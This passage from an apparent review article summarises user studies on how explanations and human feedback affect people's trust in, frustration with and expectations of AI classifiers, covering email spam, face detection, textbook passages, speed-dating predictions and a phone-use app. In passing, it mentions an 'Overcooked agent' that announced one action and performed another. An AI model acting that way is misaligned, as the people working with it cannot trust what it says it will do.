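Highlights also increased frustration among people who could give feedback, and there was no significant interaction between highlights and feedback. These results don't support Smith-Renner and colleagues' expectation that highlights would be frustrating mainly when people could not act on what they saw. Even people who saw highlights and could name better words were about as frustrated (48%) as people who had neither highlights nor feedback (50%).

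Participants' comments suggest that the highlights annoyed them by showing how poor the classifier was. One wrote that it had not "highlighted the best words in many cases". The method of choosing words may have added to the annoyance, because it sometimes picked words that pointed to the opposite label, more often with the weaker classifier. A different kind of explanation might have been less irritating.

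Still, frustration is a reasonable response to a classifier that gets a quarter of emails wrong. Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, 38% of people who saw highlights trusted the weaker classifier and 78% trusted the stronger one. Without highlights, 69% trusted the weaker one and 74% the stronger. People without highlights trusted the two almost equally, even though they knew the right label for about nine in ten emails and so could see most of the mistakes. The researchers did not test this difference, and the comparison is across two separate experiments. But the difference is large and fits Ghai and colleagues' finding that explanations help people tell a weak model from a strong one.

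Explanations can also lower trust by exposing faults that don't affect the answer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that first detect a few features people can recognise, such as "time pressure" in an email, and then calculate a label from them. Their two experiments with 705 people suggest that errors in detecting these features may undermine trust.

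Such doubts can help people notice a model's mistakes. In the experiment on fraudulent emails, people who saw the detected features correctly judged 68% of the emails that the classifier got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 83% with the features and 81% without them. Doubts can also be misplaced, because a classifier may miss a feature and still reach the right label. In Teso and Kersting's questionnaire, wrong highlights made students doubt a model that had started to answer correctly.

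### Asking for detailed feedback without an explanation

With the stronger classifier, neither highlights nor feedback significantly affected frustration. Trust depended on the combination of the two (p = 0.004 for the interaction). Among people who saw no highlights, 90% trusted the classifier if they gave no feedback, but only 63% did if they had to name three words for every email. No other difference in trust between two groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

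Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the system needs it or how best to help. Asking for it may also make a good classifier look unfinished. Trust was higher, at 83%, among people who named words and saw highlights, so explaining the classifier's reasons may prevent the loss of trust. But that group did not differ significantly from the group that named words without highlights, so the evidence that asking for words lowers trust is stronger than the evidence that highlights restore it.

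The classifier did not change while people were using it. Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback afterward to measure how much it would improve the classifier's accuracy. The weaker classifier's accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 86.2% with word feedback and 83.6% with label feedback. The stronger classifier's rose from 94.4% to 95.8% with words and 95.1% with labels. In both experiments, the improvement differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between people who had seen highlights and people who had not.

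Highlights therefore strongly affected how people felt about the weaker classifier, but hardly affected how much it could learn from their feedback. They also made people somewhat more likely to repeat the classifier's own words. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words people named were already among its top three if they saw highlights, compared with 21% if they did not. With the stronger one, the figures were 52% and 40%. This copying had no noticeable effect on the retrained classifiers.

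### Expecting the model to improve

Participants also said whether they expected the classifier to do better on another set of emails. With the weaker classifier, 76% of those who had named words expected an improvement, compared with 59% of those who had given labels and 47% of those who had given no feedback. Only the difference between naming words and giving no feedback was significant.

Smith-Renner and colleagues found no significant effect of highlights in either experiment. They had thought highlights might raise expectations too, because people often assume that someone who can explain a mistake will learn from it.

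Many people expected the classifier to learn without feedback. Of the 60 who gave the weaker classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would correctly label an email it had got wrong earlier. More than a quarter said it would learn from its mistakes, and only 13% recognised that it had nothing to learn from. In the second experiment, one participant wrote that the classifier would learn from each new experience as "the machine gains consciousness".

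These expectations make the trust ratings harder to interpret. The researchers had told people who gave feedback that the classifier would use it after the 20th email, so some may have been rating the better classifier they expected to get. This could explain why people who named words trusted the weaker classifier more than people who gave no feedback did, even though they judged it less accurate. A designer who measured only trust would miss that they thought the current classifier was less accurate.

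### Does correcting errors make a system look worse?

People who correct a system might value it more because they have influenced it, or less because they have spent time on its mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 people and a simulated face detector. Each participant looked at 90 pictures. The detector got 18 of them wrong, either by missing a face or by drawing a box around something else.

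Half the participants removed wrong boxes and drew missing ones, while the other half only said whether each result was right. The researchers told the first group that the detector would learn from their corrections after every 30 pictures, but they had decided all the results in advance. The detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

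People who corrected boxes estimated the detector's accuracy to be lower and trusted it less (p < 0.01 for both), whether the detector had improved or become worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors more vividly because they had to spend time fixing them. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's ratings. The two groups also differed in whether they expected the system to learn.

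Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated these two differences. In the first of three experiments, they analysed data from 107 people who used the face detector with its accuracy fixed at 80%. Some corrected boxes and others only judged the results. In each group, some believed the detector was learning from them and others did not.

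People who corrected boxes rated the detector's change over time more negatively (p < 0.05), and this was the only significant difference. The effect on perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050), and the researchers classify it as not significant. There was no significant effect on trust. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that correcting boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy.

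Believing that the detector was learning made no significant difference to any of these measures. This fits the idea that correcting errors matters more than what people think will happen to their corrections. But the experiment reused data from two of the 2020 groups and collected new data only for the other two, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. Together, the studies give some reason to think that correcting obvious errors makes a system look worse, but the effect on trust is uncertain.

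#### Two experiments with text

The other two experiments used a classifier that labeled passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook. Everyone saw the five words that had contributed most to each label. One group gave no feedback. Another gave decision feedback by correcting the labels, and also rated how relevant the five words were. The third did both and also gave explanation-based feedback by choosing a better list of words.

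The classifier was right on 80% of the 45 passages, but Honeycutt and colleagues had altered it to use some bad reasons, such as treating "hardware" as evidence of a history book. In the second experiment, they analysed data from 144 crowd workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. In the third, they analysed data from 94 computer science students, who saw the passages in different orders.

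| Experiment | People analysed | Effect of feedback group on perceived accuracy | Effect of feedback group on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (crowd workers) | 144 | p = 0.389 | p = 0.431 |
| Third (students) | 94 | p = 0.422 | p = 0.226 |

Neither perceived accuracy nor trust differed significantly between the groups in either experiment, so there was no sign that letting people correct the classifier's reasons raised or lowered their trust in it. Because everyone saw the words, these experiments don't test whether the explanations themselves changed trust.

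As in the first experiment, the researchers kept the model fixed so that people in every group would judge the same system. The experiments therefore test the effect of giving feedback, not the effect of seeing its results. Someone who corrects a real classifier and sees it improve might react quite differently.

People's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose during both text experiments, although its actual accuracy stayed at 80%. The researchers had not told the people who gave no feedback that the classifier would learn, so a belief that it had been updated can't fully explain the rise. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. If so, repeated explanations could make an unchanged system look better, but testing this would require a group that saw no explanations.

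#### Facts and opinions

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the effect of giving feedback depends on whether the feedback is a matter of fact or opinion. Moving a box that misses a face corrects a factual mistake, whereas choosing the five words that best identify a history book is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching the system to think as you do. They cite earlier research in which people were more satisfied with, or more willing to use, systems they could adjust to their own preferences.

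This is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. The face detector and the text classifier differed in many ways, and only the text classifier came with explanations. Some evidence also counts against it. People who corrected labels for whether a passage came from a history book, which is a matter of fact, did not trust the classifier significantly less than people who gave no feedback. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, people who chose words thought the classifier was less accurate, even though the choice was partly a matter of opinion.

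Effort may also matter. Correcting a label takes one click, while redrawing boxes takes longer and makes people notice each error more. A better test would use the same system and corrections that take equal effort, and vary only whether there was a single right answer.

### Learning whether predictions came true

People can also judge an AI by its results instead of its reasons. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared how the two affect trust in experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimates and could revise their own.

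One group of participants saw no explanation, another saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI in general, and a third saw a chart of those that most influenced it for that couple. After each final estimate, half of each group also learned what the couple had decided (outcome feedback).

The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

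Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the AI's. Someone who starts at 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and changes to 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the AI gives 0, and adopting its estimate gives 1. The measure doesn't show whether people are right to follow the AI.

In both of Ahn and colleagues' experiments, outcome feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations. The two kinds of explanation increased it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of these four increases was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the experiments, explanations had a small positive effect, but this result depended on how they treated cases in which a person's first estimate was already close to the AI's.

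Seeing the AI's estimates improved people's accuracy in every group, because the AI was better than they were on average, but the extra trust added little to this gain. Explanations had no significant effect on the size of people's errors. Outcome feedback significantly reduced errors in the first experiment but not in the second (p = 0.37).

Outcome feedback could also lower trust. In an exploratory analysis, people who had followed the AI and done worse as a result relied on it less when assessing the next couple, and their errors then tended to increase. A single bad experience could therefore discourage people from relying on an AI that would usually have helped them.

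With the face detector, by contrast, paying attention to errors made the system look worse. One possible reason for the difference is that people rarely fail to recognise a face, so every mistake by the detector looks foolish. Few people can reliably predict who will want a second date, and outcome feedback showed participants that the AI often predicted this better than they did. A track record may build trust mainly when the AI does well at something people find hard.

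Outcome feedback is not always available. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a patient develops a disease, and in many annotation projects the reviewer's label is the only answer. Explanations may be more useful then, but these experiments give little reason to expect explanations to build as much trust as a visible record of the AI's success.

### How long people keep giving useful feedback

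People seem willing to give feedback at first. In both of Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, participants strongly agreed that being able to give feedback was important, whether or not they saw explanations. The average ratings were 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7.

That willingness may not last, because feedback improves a model less as the model gets better. Naming words for 20 emails raised the weaker classifier's accuracy by almost ten percentage points but the stronger one's by only 1.4. Yet in both experiments, people who named words were the most likely to expect an improvement. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt a system had ignored their feedback became more frustrated than if they had never been able to give any. A system that asks for corrections and then barely changes may disappoint people, as the Overcooked agent may have when it announced one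 action and did another.

A designer could therefore ask for detailed feedback early, when it makes the most difference, and ask for less as the model improves. Showing people what their corrections have changed might also help. Both are reasonable inferences, but none of the experiments described so far in this section tested them. Sessions mostly lasted 10 to 25 minutes, and people who had to give feedback could not stop giving it, so the researchers could measure frustration but not whether it made anyone give up.

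*Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues, 2024) provides rare evidence from everyday life. The study used a phone app that predicted when people were using their phones too much and interrupted them. During the four weeks of interruptions, each of the 71 participants had some days with explanations and some without. The explanations were icons for the kinds of information behind the prediction, such as location or recent app use. The same model made the predictions on both kinds of day, and it learned from people's answers every night.

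People could say with one click whether they agreed that they should not be using the app at that moment. Answering was optional, but they responded to 39,188 of 47,939 interruptions, or about 82%. They hardly ever used the option to label their phone use later. This suggests that people will keep giving feedback for weeks if it is quick and part of what they are already doing. However, the researchers paid participants according to how fully they took part, and 49 of the 127 people who started dropped out, many because of technical problems. The overall response rate also does not show whether people answered less often as the weeks passed, or whether explanations kept them answering.

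With explanations, people marked about 54% more of the interruptions as correct, in relative terms. Orzikulova and colleagues describe this as higher accuracy, but the same model made the predictions with and without explanations, so the change was in people's answers. The explanations may have helped people recognise that they were overusing their phones, or persuaded them to agree with wrong predictions. Which of these happened matters because the model then learned from those answers. There was no independent measure of overuse to settle it.

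Trust ratings were slightly higher with explanations (r = 0.16, where 0 means no effect and 1 the largest possible). But people's total phone use did not fall further. Compared with before the interruptions began, they opened the monitored apps 8% less often on days with explanations and 10% less often on days without them, and this difference was not significant.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes several other studies of repeated use. In one, logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections. These studies examine whether people rely on AI appropriately over time, but not whether they can still judge well without it. This omission matters for feedback because a reviewer who can no longer judge a case independently can teach the model little.

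To find out how long explanations keep feedback useful, researchers would need to spend several months running a system that really learns, with and without explanations, and let people stop giving feedback when they want. They could track the response rate to see whether people were still willing to help, and include some cases with known answers throughout to check whether the feedback was still useful.
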